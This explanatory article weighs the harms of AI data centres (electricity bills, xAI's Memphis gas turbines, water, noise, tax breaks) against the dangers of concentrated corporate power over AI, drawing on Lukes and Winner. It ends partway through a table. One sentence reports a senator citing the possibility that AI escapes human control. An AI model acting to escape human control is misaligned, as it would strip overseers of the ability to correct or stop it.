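# Whether concentrated power over AI threatens the public more than data centres do

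## Data centres, AI companies and the dispute over them

A data centre is a building full of networked computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies have run them for decades, and email, online banking and video streaming all depend on them. The newest ones are far larger and can hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots. In the United States, local objections to these buildings grew into a national political cause during 2025 and 2026. Some critics of the AI industry reply that the buildings are the wrong target, because the public has more to fear from the small number of companies, owners and officials who control AI.

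### From a question to a power station

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, their phone or laptop does very little of the work. It sends the text over the internet to a data centre, perhaps hundreds of miles away, where software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the program that combines them with the tokens. Each run of the program produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the program again until the answer is complete. OpenAI owns the model. Like Anthropic and Google, OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models.

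The arithmetic happens on chips that can do thousands of multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Whoever buys the chips owns what the industry calls compute, the capacity to train and run models. The biggest buyers, known as hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. A frontier developer does not have to be a hyperscaler. OpenAI has rented most of its compute from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, whereas Google runs its models on its own machines.

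Hyperscalers build many of their own data centres, but some belong to property developers, who buy the land, arrange the power connection and lease out the finished space. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a project in Saline Township, Michigan, backed by OpenAI and Oracle. When local officials voted against it, the developers sued. Residents who object to "an OpenAI data centre" may therefore end up in a dispute with a developer they have never heard of.

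Data centres usually get their electricity over the public grid from a utility, the company or public body that supplies power in the area, often at prices that a state regulator sets. The utility may own the power stations or buy from firms that do. Some data centres are closer to their power source. Amazon chose a site beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Elon Musk's company xAI uses gas turbines for its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, as the writer and organiser Astra Taylor described in the Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat inside the machines, and removing that heat with fans, chillers or evaporating water causes much of the noise and water use.

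One company can own several of these stages. Google designs some of its own chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells the products that run on them. In *Corporate Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the big technology firms control key inputs at every level of AI supply. That is truer of some inputs than others. Even Google depends on outside factories to make its chips and on utilities for most of its electricity.

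### Training and inference

Developers build a model through a process called training, which starts with parameters set at random. Computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shift every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds, the developer adjusts the model further using graded answers and practice tasks. Running the finished model to answer someone's question is called inference.

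By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as the unit for counting compute, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a single chip would need about 475 years. Ten thousand chips could finish in two and a half weeks. The largest training runs take a hundred times as many operations or more, and at that size even 100,000 chips need nearly six months.

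Those chips also have to work together. Each one handles part of the text or part of the model, and they must combine their results before each new step can start. Slow connections would leave expensive chips idle, so developers prefer to pack them close together and join them with very fast cables. This favours a few enormous sites over many small ones.

Inference takes little computation per question, but the total becomes large over a billion questions. Each token requires about two operations per parameter. Many current models write out long working before answering, so this estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per reply. The same 100-billion-parameter model then needs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per reply, or five seconds of one H100 at the speed it reaches in training. A billion such replies a day would keep about 58,000 chips busy continuously. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling,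 draws 1.4 kilowatts, together they need about 80 megawatts. The real figure would probably be higher, because chips that answer questions spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory.

Unlike training, inference can be spread across many sites that run copies of the model, and some of it could move to people's own devices. Schneier and Sanders think demand for large data centres may therefore fall as developers make good models smaller. For now, companies are still investing heavily in them. Schneier and Sanders's essay puts American spending on data centre infrastructure at about three-quarters of a trillion dollars in 2026.

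### How the dispute arose

Residents had fought individual data centres before, but in 2025 their campaigns began to join up. In Tucson, Arizona, a thousand people came to a summer meeting about Project Blue, a huge AI data centre whose developer wanted city water. In August the council voted unanimously not to annex the land, which meant no city water, according to Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers*. In Georgia, where data centres' effect on electricity bills became an election issue, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates utilities, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). In December environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on approving and building data centres in an open letter published by Food & Water Watch, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). Senator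 Bernie Sanders of Vermont endorsed the idea the same month, probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*.

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to impose a moratorium on data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14. President Donald Trump had warned states against regulating the industry, arguing that it would cost jobs and help China (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, ABC11). The order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch,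 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*), which is enough for roughly 36,000 H100 chips. By August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Seven in ten Americans told pollsters that they opposed an AI data centre in their area, and candidates in the November midterm elections took up the cause. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums, though few voters ranked the issue among their top concerns (ABC News, 2026, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). In early December a stricter New York bill was on its way to Hochul's desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

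Ireland and the Netherlands began restricting new data centres before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for reasons that had more to do with land and the grid than with AI. Irish data centres use about a fifth of the country's metered electricity, and from about 2022 the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin for several years because the local network was short of capacity. The Dutch government froze permits for the largest sites for nine months in 2022.

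### Four positions

The first position, held by the environmental campaign group Food & Water Watch, is that data centres themselves cause the harm. The group's letter blames the building boom for higher electricity bills, heavy water use and more pollution from fossil fuels, and asks for a halt until adequate regulations are in force. The letter also mentions lost jobs and economic concentration, but treats them as effects of AI that the physical damage makes worse.

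Astra Taylor and the community organiser Saul Levin value the fight against data centres mainly for the leverage it gives over AI companies. In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (2026), they call data centres "an industry choke point that people can reach out and touch". A choke point is a stage of supply that few actors control and others depend on, so blocking it stops what follows. They argue that people without money or political connections cannot easily confront an AI company but can pack a zoning meeting, and that a company that cannot build has a reason to accept rules.

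Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist (not the senator), think the campaign against data centres may distract from concentrated power. They accept that the local complaints are legitimate, but regard the wealth and political influence of AI companies as the greatest danger. They suspect that those companies would rather argue about construction than about how their products should be used. They want opponents to go on to demand taxes on AI computation, state regulation and publicly controlled AI systems.

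A fourth group sees no case for heavy intervention against either data centres or AI companies. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, call the claims about energy use and utility bills "vastly overblown" and say there are better remedies than a moratorium. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues that fears of a few firms monopolising the data needed for AI are exaggerated, and that early regulation could do more to stifle innovation than to protect competition. Data is only one input to AI, so this argument does not settle whether chips or computing capacity are too concentrated.

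### Two questions that people run together

The dispute often treats what endangers the public most and what the public should act against first as the same question. An example is *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February 2026 statement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. In it, Sanders cites land, water and electricity costs, the loss of tens of millions of jobs, the possibility that AI escapes human control, and the power of "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". He proposes one remedy for all of these very different dangers. A pause in construction would directly affect the demand for land and water, but its effect on the billionaires' power is much harder to predict.

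Data centres are the most visible part of AI and have become a proxy for people's views of AI itself, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). A vote to ban one doesn't show whether voters were worried about water bills, jobs or Elon Musk.

Which threat is worse and which one to act on first are separate questions, because a town council may be able to vote soon on a lesser danger while a graver one offers no obvious place to start. Taylor and Levin are as worried about corporate power as Schneier and Sanders are, and their disagreement with critics of the movement is largely about tactics. Holly Buck, an environment scholar at the University at Buffalo, shares the worry but opposes a moratorium because she expects it to concentrate wealth further. She would regulate AI as a public utility instead. Answering the first question requires comparing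 how bad the harms are, how many people they reach and whether anyone can undo them. The second depends much more on whether a company gives way, sues or builds somewhere else after a community rejects a data centre.

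## What makes one threat greater than another

People may judge one threat greater than another by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how likely it is, how long it lasts, or whether anyone can undo it. These measures often give different rankings. A data centre whose fans keep its neighbours awake does certain but moderate harm to a few hundred people, and the noise ends when the fans stop. A company that used its control of AI to put itself beyond the law might harm a whole country for decades, but nobody knows how likely that is.

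It is easy to confuse how long a harm lasts with whether it can be reversed. An unfair electricity charge can still be refundable after twenty years, but nobody can reverse a fatal asthma attack, which is over within hours.

### Weighing the five measures

*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide, advises companies that have to choose which human rights problems to deal with first. It judges severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation. Money counts as a remedy only as far as it achieves that. The guide treats probability separately and says that a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm lower priority. This rule protects people from companies that would risk their lives because the harm is unlikely. Applied without limit, though, it would let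 almost any imaginable catastrophe take priority over an injury that is happening now.

The table below shows how much the comparison between threats depends on the weights. It gives invented scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), to an imaginary polluting data centre and an imaginary company that might one day be able to dictate national policy.

| Measure | Polluting data centre | Company that might dictate policy |
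|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 5 |
| People affected | 1 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 5 | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | 4 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 2 | 4 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **14** | **19** |
| **Total with likelihood counted three times** | **24** | **21** |

Two people can rank the threats differently without either being wrong about the facts, because the ranking depends on how they weight each factor. With equal weights, the company is the greater threat. If someone cares more about harm that is sure to happen and triples the weight on likelihood, the data centre becomes the greater threat.

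Multiplying the size of a harm by its probability is a better way to compare threats than adding up scores, because a threat with no chance of happening could still get a high total. Suppose pollution is certain to harm 10,000 people, and an abuse of power would harm 100 million people just as badly and for just as long. The expected harm is equal if the abuse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm from the abuse is a hundred times greater. Researchers can use air monitors and health records to estimate how many people a power plant makes ill, but they have no such records for an event that has never happened. The ranking can therefore depend on a probability that experts might put at 1 in 20 or 1 in 100,000.

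### Source, instrument and lever

Where to act against a harm depends partly on the role a thing plays in it. A source produces the harm or decides that it will happen. An instrument is what someone uses to inflict it, and a lever is what someone else can use to stop it.

Gas turbines that pollute the air around a data centre are a source of harm. If a police chief uses software in the same building to track political opponents, the chief is the source of harm and the data centre is an instrument. If the city council can suspend the building's operating permit until the tracking stops, the permit is a lever. If the council cannot dismiss the chief, suspending the permit could be its best option, even though the building is not the main source of the danger.

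The UN advice uses the same idea, defining leverage as a company's ability to change another party's wrongful practices. For example, a clothing brand that threatens to drop a supplier over locked fire exits has leverage over a factory it does not run.

Blocking the instrument of a threat may fail if the people using it can find another. The police chief could move the software to a data centre in the next state. Blocking works best when substitutes are scarce, slow to arrange or expensive, so Taylor and Levin's case for blocking data centres depends on AI companies having few other places to build. Campaigners could still be right to target data centres even if critics show that the companies are the main source of danger.

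### The change-of-owner test

One way to separate the harm a data centre causes from the harm its owner causes is to imagine that someone else owns it. Any harm that would remain comes from the building or the way it runs, and the rest comes from the owner.

Friedrich Engels asked a similar question in 1872, as the political theorist Winner (1980) recounts in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. Engels told anarchists to imagine that workers had taken over the land and the machinery, and argued that authority would still not disappear. In a cotton mill the steam engine set the pace, so workers would still have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinated the work.

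Suppose a billionaire owns a data centre whose turbines emit 100 tonnes a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs. The city buys it and at first runs it exactly as before, so the neighbours' air doesn't change. A year later, under pressure from voters, the city fits pollution controls that the billionaire had refused to pay for, and emissions fall to 10 tonnes a year. The billionaire's refusal therefore accounted for 90 of the original 100 tonnes, and the turbines would emit the other 10 whoever owned them.

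The test gives this answer only if the city behaves better than the billionaire did. A city that relies on the data centre's income might be slower to fine itself than to fine a private company. The sale might also leave control over AI unchanged. If the city leases the machines to the same AI company as before, that company still decides what its models do.

The reverse test is whether a person or company would keep its power if it lost its data centres. An AI company that rents every computer it uses may have a leading model, hundreds of millions of users and enough money to finance election campaigns, all without owning a data centre. But if the owners switched off the machines, its chatbot would stop working within minutes.

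If dozens of firms have spare chips to rent out, the company loses a few days of business. If only three have enough, and each sells a rival chatbot, they can dictate its prices or shut it out, so they hold some of the power that seemed to be the company's. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes a 2023 finding by Kak and colleagues that almost every AI start-up and research lab depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing. Anyone who uses the reverse test therefore has to specify whether the company loses ownership of the machines or the use of them.

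### Lukes: power that leaves no record

The reverse test can still miss power that works without anyone visibly using it. In the late 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied whether a small elite ran New Haven, Connecticut. He recorded who proposed, vetoed and won decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

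The political theorist Lukes argues in *Power* (2005, expanded from a 1974 book) that Dahl's method detects only the most visible kind of power, winning decisions. Two of Dahl's critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, had already argued that a group also has power if it can keep a damaging issue off the agenda, so that it never comes to a decision. Lukes adds a third kind, shaping what people want. People who see their situation as natural, or cannot imagine an alternative, do not complain, so nobody has to keep their complaints off the agenda.

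An AI company could have all of these kinds of power in one town. It wins a council vote on its data centre. Councillors never propose a tax on computing because they fear the company will leave. Residents who get their news from the company's chatbot gradually stop seeing such a tax as reasonable. A researcher using Dahl's method would record only the vote.

Lukes's best evidence is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and which depended on the company for its prosperity, waited until 1962. US Steel seldom intervened. When campaigners complained, its executives nodded sympathetically and took no position, which left the campaigners with nobody to fight. Crenson also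 analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The comparison suggests how concentrated power can make a physical harm worse. Both cities had smoke, but Gary's residents went without controls for thirteen more years. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked, so concentrated power may not explain the whole difference. According to Lukes, the issue eventually moved forward largely because of the threat of state or federal action.

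The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that if researchers can decide what people's "real" interests are, they can dismiss anyone who disagrees as deluded, and no evidence could prove them wrong. For example, a resident might welcome a data centre because its taxes pay for the local school. The company may have misled her, or she may have decided the school was worth the noise.

Lukes replies that there can be evidence, though never conclusive evidence. Researchers can compare similar places where the powerful party is weaker, as Crenson did, or watch what people do when its power weakens. Gary is an easy case because hardly anyone wants to breathe soot, and even there Lukes has to assume that people would not have lost their jobs because of cleaner air. But in data centre disputes, residents often disagree about jobs and tax income. A claim that a company has shaped what the public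 wants therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it won a vote.

### Winner: politics built into machines

Lukes looks for power in relations between people and institutions. Winner thinks technology can also embody power.

Winner's modest claim is that a design can settle a political question. His best-known example is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of the official Robert Moses, Winner says that Moses built them too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. He also describes a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and suited large farms. After it was introduced, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far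 as Winner knew, nobody had planned these losses.

The bolder claim is that some technologies favour a particular political arrangement whoever adopts them. Winner distinguishes technologies that require an arrangement from those merely compatible with it. He thinks an atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government. Supporters of solar power usually claim only that it suits local democracy, because a town can run its own panels. They accept that a dictatorship could use them too.

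Large AI data centres seem to fit the weaker description. The largest sites are very compatible with concentrated control, because somebody has to coordinate the thousands of chips in a training run and few organisations can afford one. But a government or a group of universities could run the same machines under different rules. If the technology did require concentrated control, changing the owner would only put someone else in charge. Winner adds that societies have the most choice when a technology is new, because equipment, investment and habit later make their decisions hard to reverse.

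The strongest attack on Winner's argument concerns Robert Moses's low parkway bridges. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) points out that the rules already barred buses from parkways, that people could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes, and that the story about Moses's motive rests on two interviews from decades later. If a rule kept the buses out, the height of the bridges made little difference. Similarly, contracts, property law and weak regulation might concentrate power while people blame data centres.

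The historical question is still open. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, measured the bridges and changed his mind. He told Newsday in *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were "substantially lower" than those on comparable roads. But according to an email quoted by History News Network, the landscape architect in charge of the design said the height was due to cost.

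Winner's general point can hold without the bridge example. *The Public Thing* accepts Joerges's correction but maintains that artefacts can have political consequences whether or not anyone intended them. The tomato harvester is better evidence for this than the bridges, because its effects did not depend on a secret motive. But ownership mattered there as well, since small growers might have kept more of their business if they could have shared the machines.

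### Comparing a building with a group of people

Some readers will think that data centres and the people who hold power over AI are too different to compare as threats, because a building has no intentions and asthma is nothing like losing a political voice. The two threats also overlap, since powerful people own many of the data centres.

Intentions matter when assigning blame, but they are not needed to compare dangers. Floods have no motives, yet governments compare the harm people would suffer from floods and from crime when deciding how much to spend on flood defences and policing.

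Comparing different kinds of harm is a bigger problem, because cases of asthma and lost political influence have no common unit. If one threat is worse on all five measures, it is the greater threat however the measures are weighted. Otherwise, the ranking depends partly on what people value, and anyone who offers a ranking should state the weights behind it.

There is no sensible way to divide the blame between a data centre and its owner when the harm depends on both. In the example of the turbines, closing the data centre would prevent all 100 tonnes of pollution, and an owner willing to clean up the turbines would prevent 90. These figures add up to 190 because 90 tonnes depend on both the turbines and the owner's refusal to clean them up, and so are counted twice. The remedies can still be compared by how much harm each would prevent, and at what cost.

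Power is also harder to observe than pollution. In 1974 Lukes defined power as affecting people against their interests. He later called this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use. A company may have done little damage so far and still leave millions of people dependent on its goodwill. Counting only past damage would miss that danger. But the company may never abuse its power, so a fair estimate has to include how likely abuse is and whether voters, courts or competitors could stop it in time.

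## The harm that data centres do

A data centre can affect electricity bills across several states, but its noise seldom carries beyond the nearest streets. The evidence also varies in quality. Economists can study years of electricity prices, but the evidence in the best-known pollution case, xAI's gas turbines around Memphis, is mostly estimates of what the turbines could emit.

### How a data centre raises electricity bills

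A household's electricity bill covers the cost of generating power, of keeping enough power stations ready for the busiest hours, and of the wires. A large data centre can raise all three costs.

Grid operators run the cheapest power stations first. A data centre that draws power day and night makes them switch on more expensive ones, and in most American wholesale markets the last station needed sets the price that every station receives.

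Some grid operators also pay power stations to be available. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, forecasts its highest demand, normally three years ahead, adds a reserve and holds an auction to buy that much capacity. It pays every seller the price of the most expensive offer it needs. When the forecast jumps and developers cannot build new power stations in time, PJM pays the existing ones much more for the same capacity. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. A temporary cap held the price to $325 in the latest auction, for 2028–29.

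A household that draws 2.5 kilowatts (0.0025 megawatts) when demand on the system peaks would have paid $26 a year for its share of capacity at the old price (0.0025 × $28.92 × 365). At $269.92, that share cost $246, an increase of about $18 a month. Consumers for Better Grid's *Real Solutions Rising Bills*, a campaign site, puts the actual increase in June 2025 at $16 to $20 a month.

Data centres caused only part of that. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to them, Utility Dive reported. At $325 the same household would pay $297 a year for capacity, so the data centres' share would be $113, or just over $9 a month. Power Magazine points out that many households will pay less, because some suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts and avoid the auction price.

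Much of this money goes towards supplying data centres that companies have yet to build, which accounted for about $6.2 billion of the cost of the previous auction, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, households will have paid to keep power stations ready for demand that never came. In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM had already asked federal regulators in August to let it leave out large new customers that bring no capacity of their own, and cut their power first in a shortage. Chilsen (2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*) welcomed the plan on behalf of an Illinois consumer group but warned that it depends heavily on the states.

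In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM's auction design more than data centres, and estimate that errors in its model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be right, since a badly designed auction makes any surge in demand more expensive. Capacity is also only part of the bill. Data centres accounted for 9% of PJM's total wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, according to the monitor's figures in Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026).

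New power lines add to bills more slowly, because regulators let utilities recover the cost from customers over decades, under a formula that sets each group's share. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centre projects announced in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and new transmission for the rest. When the researchers left data centres out of the formula for sharing transmission costs, the increase grew to 1.87 cents. When they allowed new gas plants beside the data centres, it fell to 0.92 cents.

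The researchers present these figures as results of a model under set assumptions and do not claim to forecast actual bills. Companies may also cancel many of the projects, but that might help households less than expected, because the model still produced three-fifths of the wholesale increase with only a quarter of the projects.

### How a data centre can lower them

Power stations and wires cost much the same however much customers use them. A large new customer can therefore reduce everyone's bills by sharing those fixed costs, if the utility has spare capacity.

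Imagine a utility that sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year to 100,000 households. It has fixed costs of $80 million a year and pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, so it charges 13 cents. A data centre then doubles the utility's sales, and the extra demand raises the price it pays for power to 5.5 cents.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Household price per kWh | Household bill per year |
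|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $80 million | 13¢ | $1,300 |
| The utility has spare capacity and adds $10 million of equipment | $90 million | 10¢ | $1,000 |
| The utility needs $120 million of new plant and lines, and everyone shares the cost | $200 million | 15.5¢ | $1,550 |
| The same, but the data centre pays the $120 million | $200 million | 13.5¢ | $1,350 |

The same data centre saves each household $300 if the utility has spare capacity, but costs it $250 if the utility does not. Making the data centre pay for the new equipment removes all but $50 of that increase. The $50 comes from the higher price of power, so changing how the cost of lines is shared would not remove it.

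There is some evidence that American households have benefited in this way. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, studied state prices from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities. Developers may prefer states where they expect cheap power, so low prices could attract data centres rather than result from them. To get round this, the researchers used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables often follow those highways and data centres follow the cables, so the plan helps predict where data centres are. They argue that the plan has no other connection with today's electricity prices once they account for population and economic output. They estimated that 10% more data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%.

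That estimate is fragile. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor over the full period, and states with long highways for their population also tend to be large and sparsely settled, which could affect electricity prices in other ways. The researchers found almost no effect without the highway method. The study is still good evidence against the claim that data centres had been raising bills across the country, but its data end in 2024, before PJM's ninefold price increase reached customers. The researchers warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result.

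Studies of smaller areas do find some price increases. *Don't blame the data centers* cites a University of Southern California study which found that the first data centre at a point on the grid added $2.30 per megawatt-hour (less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour) to the part of the local wholesale price that reflects congestion. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, cites Georgia Tech research that found a small average increase in retail prices in some counties after a first data centre arrived.

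### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Most data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them for only a few hours a year. In 2024 xAI opened Colossus, the data centre behind its chatbot Grok, in a former factory in south-west Memphis. The local utility could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. By August 2024 xAI had installed nearly 20 turbines without applying for air permits, according to the *Letter from Memphis coalition to SCHD* (2024), which local groups sent to the Shelby County Health Department. The groups calculated that the turbines could emit about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*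 that xAI later operated as many as 35 turbines without pollution controls.

The health department treated the temporary turbines as "nonroad engines", a category meant for movable machines, which exempted them from permits. Opponents said this would let any company install turbines without notice or pollution controls (Tennessee Lookout, 2025). In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines with equipment to remove most of the nitrogen oxides (Tri-State Defender). xAI told reporters that the site would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to the Memphis television station WREG. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board voted six to one in December to end the appeal (Tri-State Defender).

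Few measurements exist of the air around xAI's Colossus data centre, and their results differ. In June 2025 contractors for the city of Memphis sampled the air at three sites over two days and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they tested for. They did not test for ozone, and two days of samples provide little information about a plant that runs all year. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used satellite data and told TIME magazine that peak nitrogen dioxide around the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. However, a peak can rise much more than the average, and satellites cannot easily distinguish the turbines' pollution from that of nearby lorries and factories. No published study has counted the illnesses that the turbines caused, if any.

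xAI then used turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2, and put them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In March 2026 Mississippi regulators issued a permit for 41 turbines there, which the NAACP (2026) condemned and appealed against in April. The NAACP also sued over what had happened before the permit. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary built and ran 27 turbines in 2025 without permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The NAACP's complaint says that tens of thousands of people live, work, worship or study close to the plant. The alleged emissions are far above the early Memphis estimate, at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company,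 bought xAI in February 2026.

The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines on constitutional grounds, and Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. Eleven days later she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the NAACP may sue under the Clean Air Act and that the turbines do not count as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026)). xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on Grok for targeting. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

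### Water, and the trouble with national totals

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop and blow the heat away with fans, which saves water but usually takes more electricity. Power stations use water too, so saving it at the data centre can increase the amount they use.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity took another 211 billion. The writer Andy Masley, in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), argues that such numbers frighten people only because nobody compares them with anything. Golf courses in the United States use around 1.5 billion gallons a day, so in less than two weeks they use more than the data centres consumed directly in the whole year. Masley also found that an error in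 units had led Karen Hao, in her book *Empire of AI*, to overstate a planned Chilean data centre's water use relative to a nearby town's by a factor of about a thousand. Hao corrected the error.

A single question also uses little energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second, and a quarter of a millilitre of water. Google left out the water that power stations use, and a long answer can take several times as much energy. Even so, someone who gives up chatbots to save water would save more by taking one slightly shorter shower. Total electricity use is a greater concern, because data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9% to 17% by 2030, according to figures that Watten and colleagues cite.

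Sceptics make a similar case about electricity bills. *Data centers & electricity* cites another Lawrence Berkeley study, which found that data centres had not raised the national average price for households. But E3 notes that the laboratory's findings on demand and prices did not hold in the PJM region, where about a fifth of Americans live.

Masley is right about the national total for water use, but that total can hide a heavy burden on one place, so a council can't use it to judge whether its own reservoir has enough water. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of all the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water on the hottest days, when other users need more too. But in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that most of them used no more water than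 a large office building.

### Noise, land, tax breaks and jobs

Cooling fans produce a steady hum that can continue all night, and low-pitched sound passes easily through walls. The Virginia commission found that the noise was usually too quiet to damage hearing, but that the constant sound disturbed some people who lived nearby. On-site power plants are often louder. Residents of Southaven have brought a proposed class action over noise from xAI's turbines. The company says the suit rests on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

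Data centres take up a tiny share of American land, but a large campus can transform a district. Developers planned 37 data centres on about 2,100 acres beside the Civil War battlefield at Manassas, Virginia. A judge cancelled the rezoning in 2025 because officials had not given proper public notice.

More than thirty states exempt servers and other data centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The state's audit commission found that building a typical data centre could employ 1,500 people at its peak, but running one took about 50, roughly half of them contractors. A company that bought $1 billion of servers under a 6% exemption would save $60 million. If that were the only cost of attracting the site, each of the 50 permanent jobs would cost $1.2 million.

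That sum overstates the loss if the company would otherwise have gone to another state, because Virginia would then have collected nothing. In 2019 the same commission estimated that 90% of the investment that received the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Counties can also collect a lot of property tax from data centres, which send no children to local schools. In one Virginia county, data centres provided almost a third of local revenue. The exemptions make less sense for the country as a whole, since states are largely paying companies to choose one state over another.

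### Which harms would survive a new owner

If a city bought a data centre and ran it in the same place under the same laws, some of these harms would continue and others might stop. The table sorts them by their main cause.

| Harm | What a new owner could change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hum of the fans | Could fit quieter fans or barriers, but must still remove the heat | Machinery |
| Land use | Very little once the site exists | Machinery |
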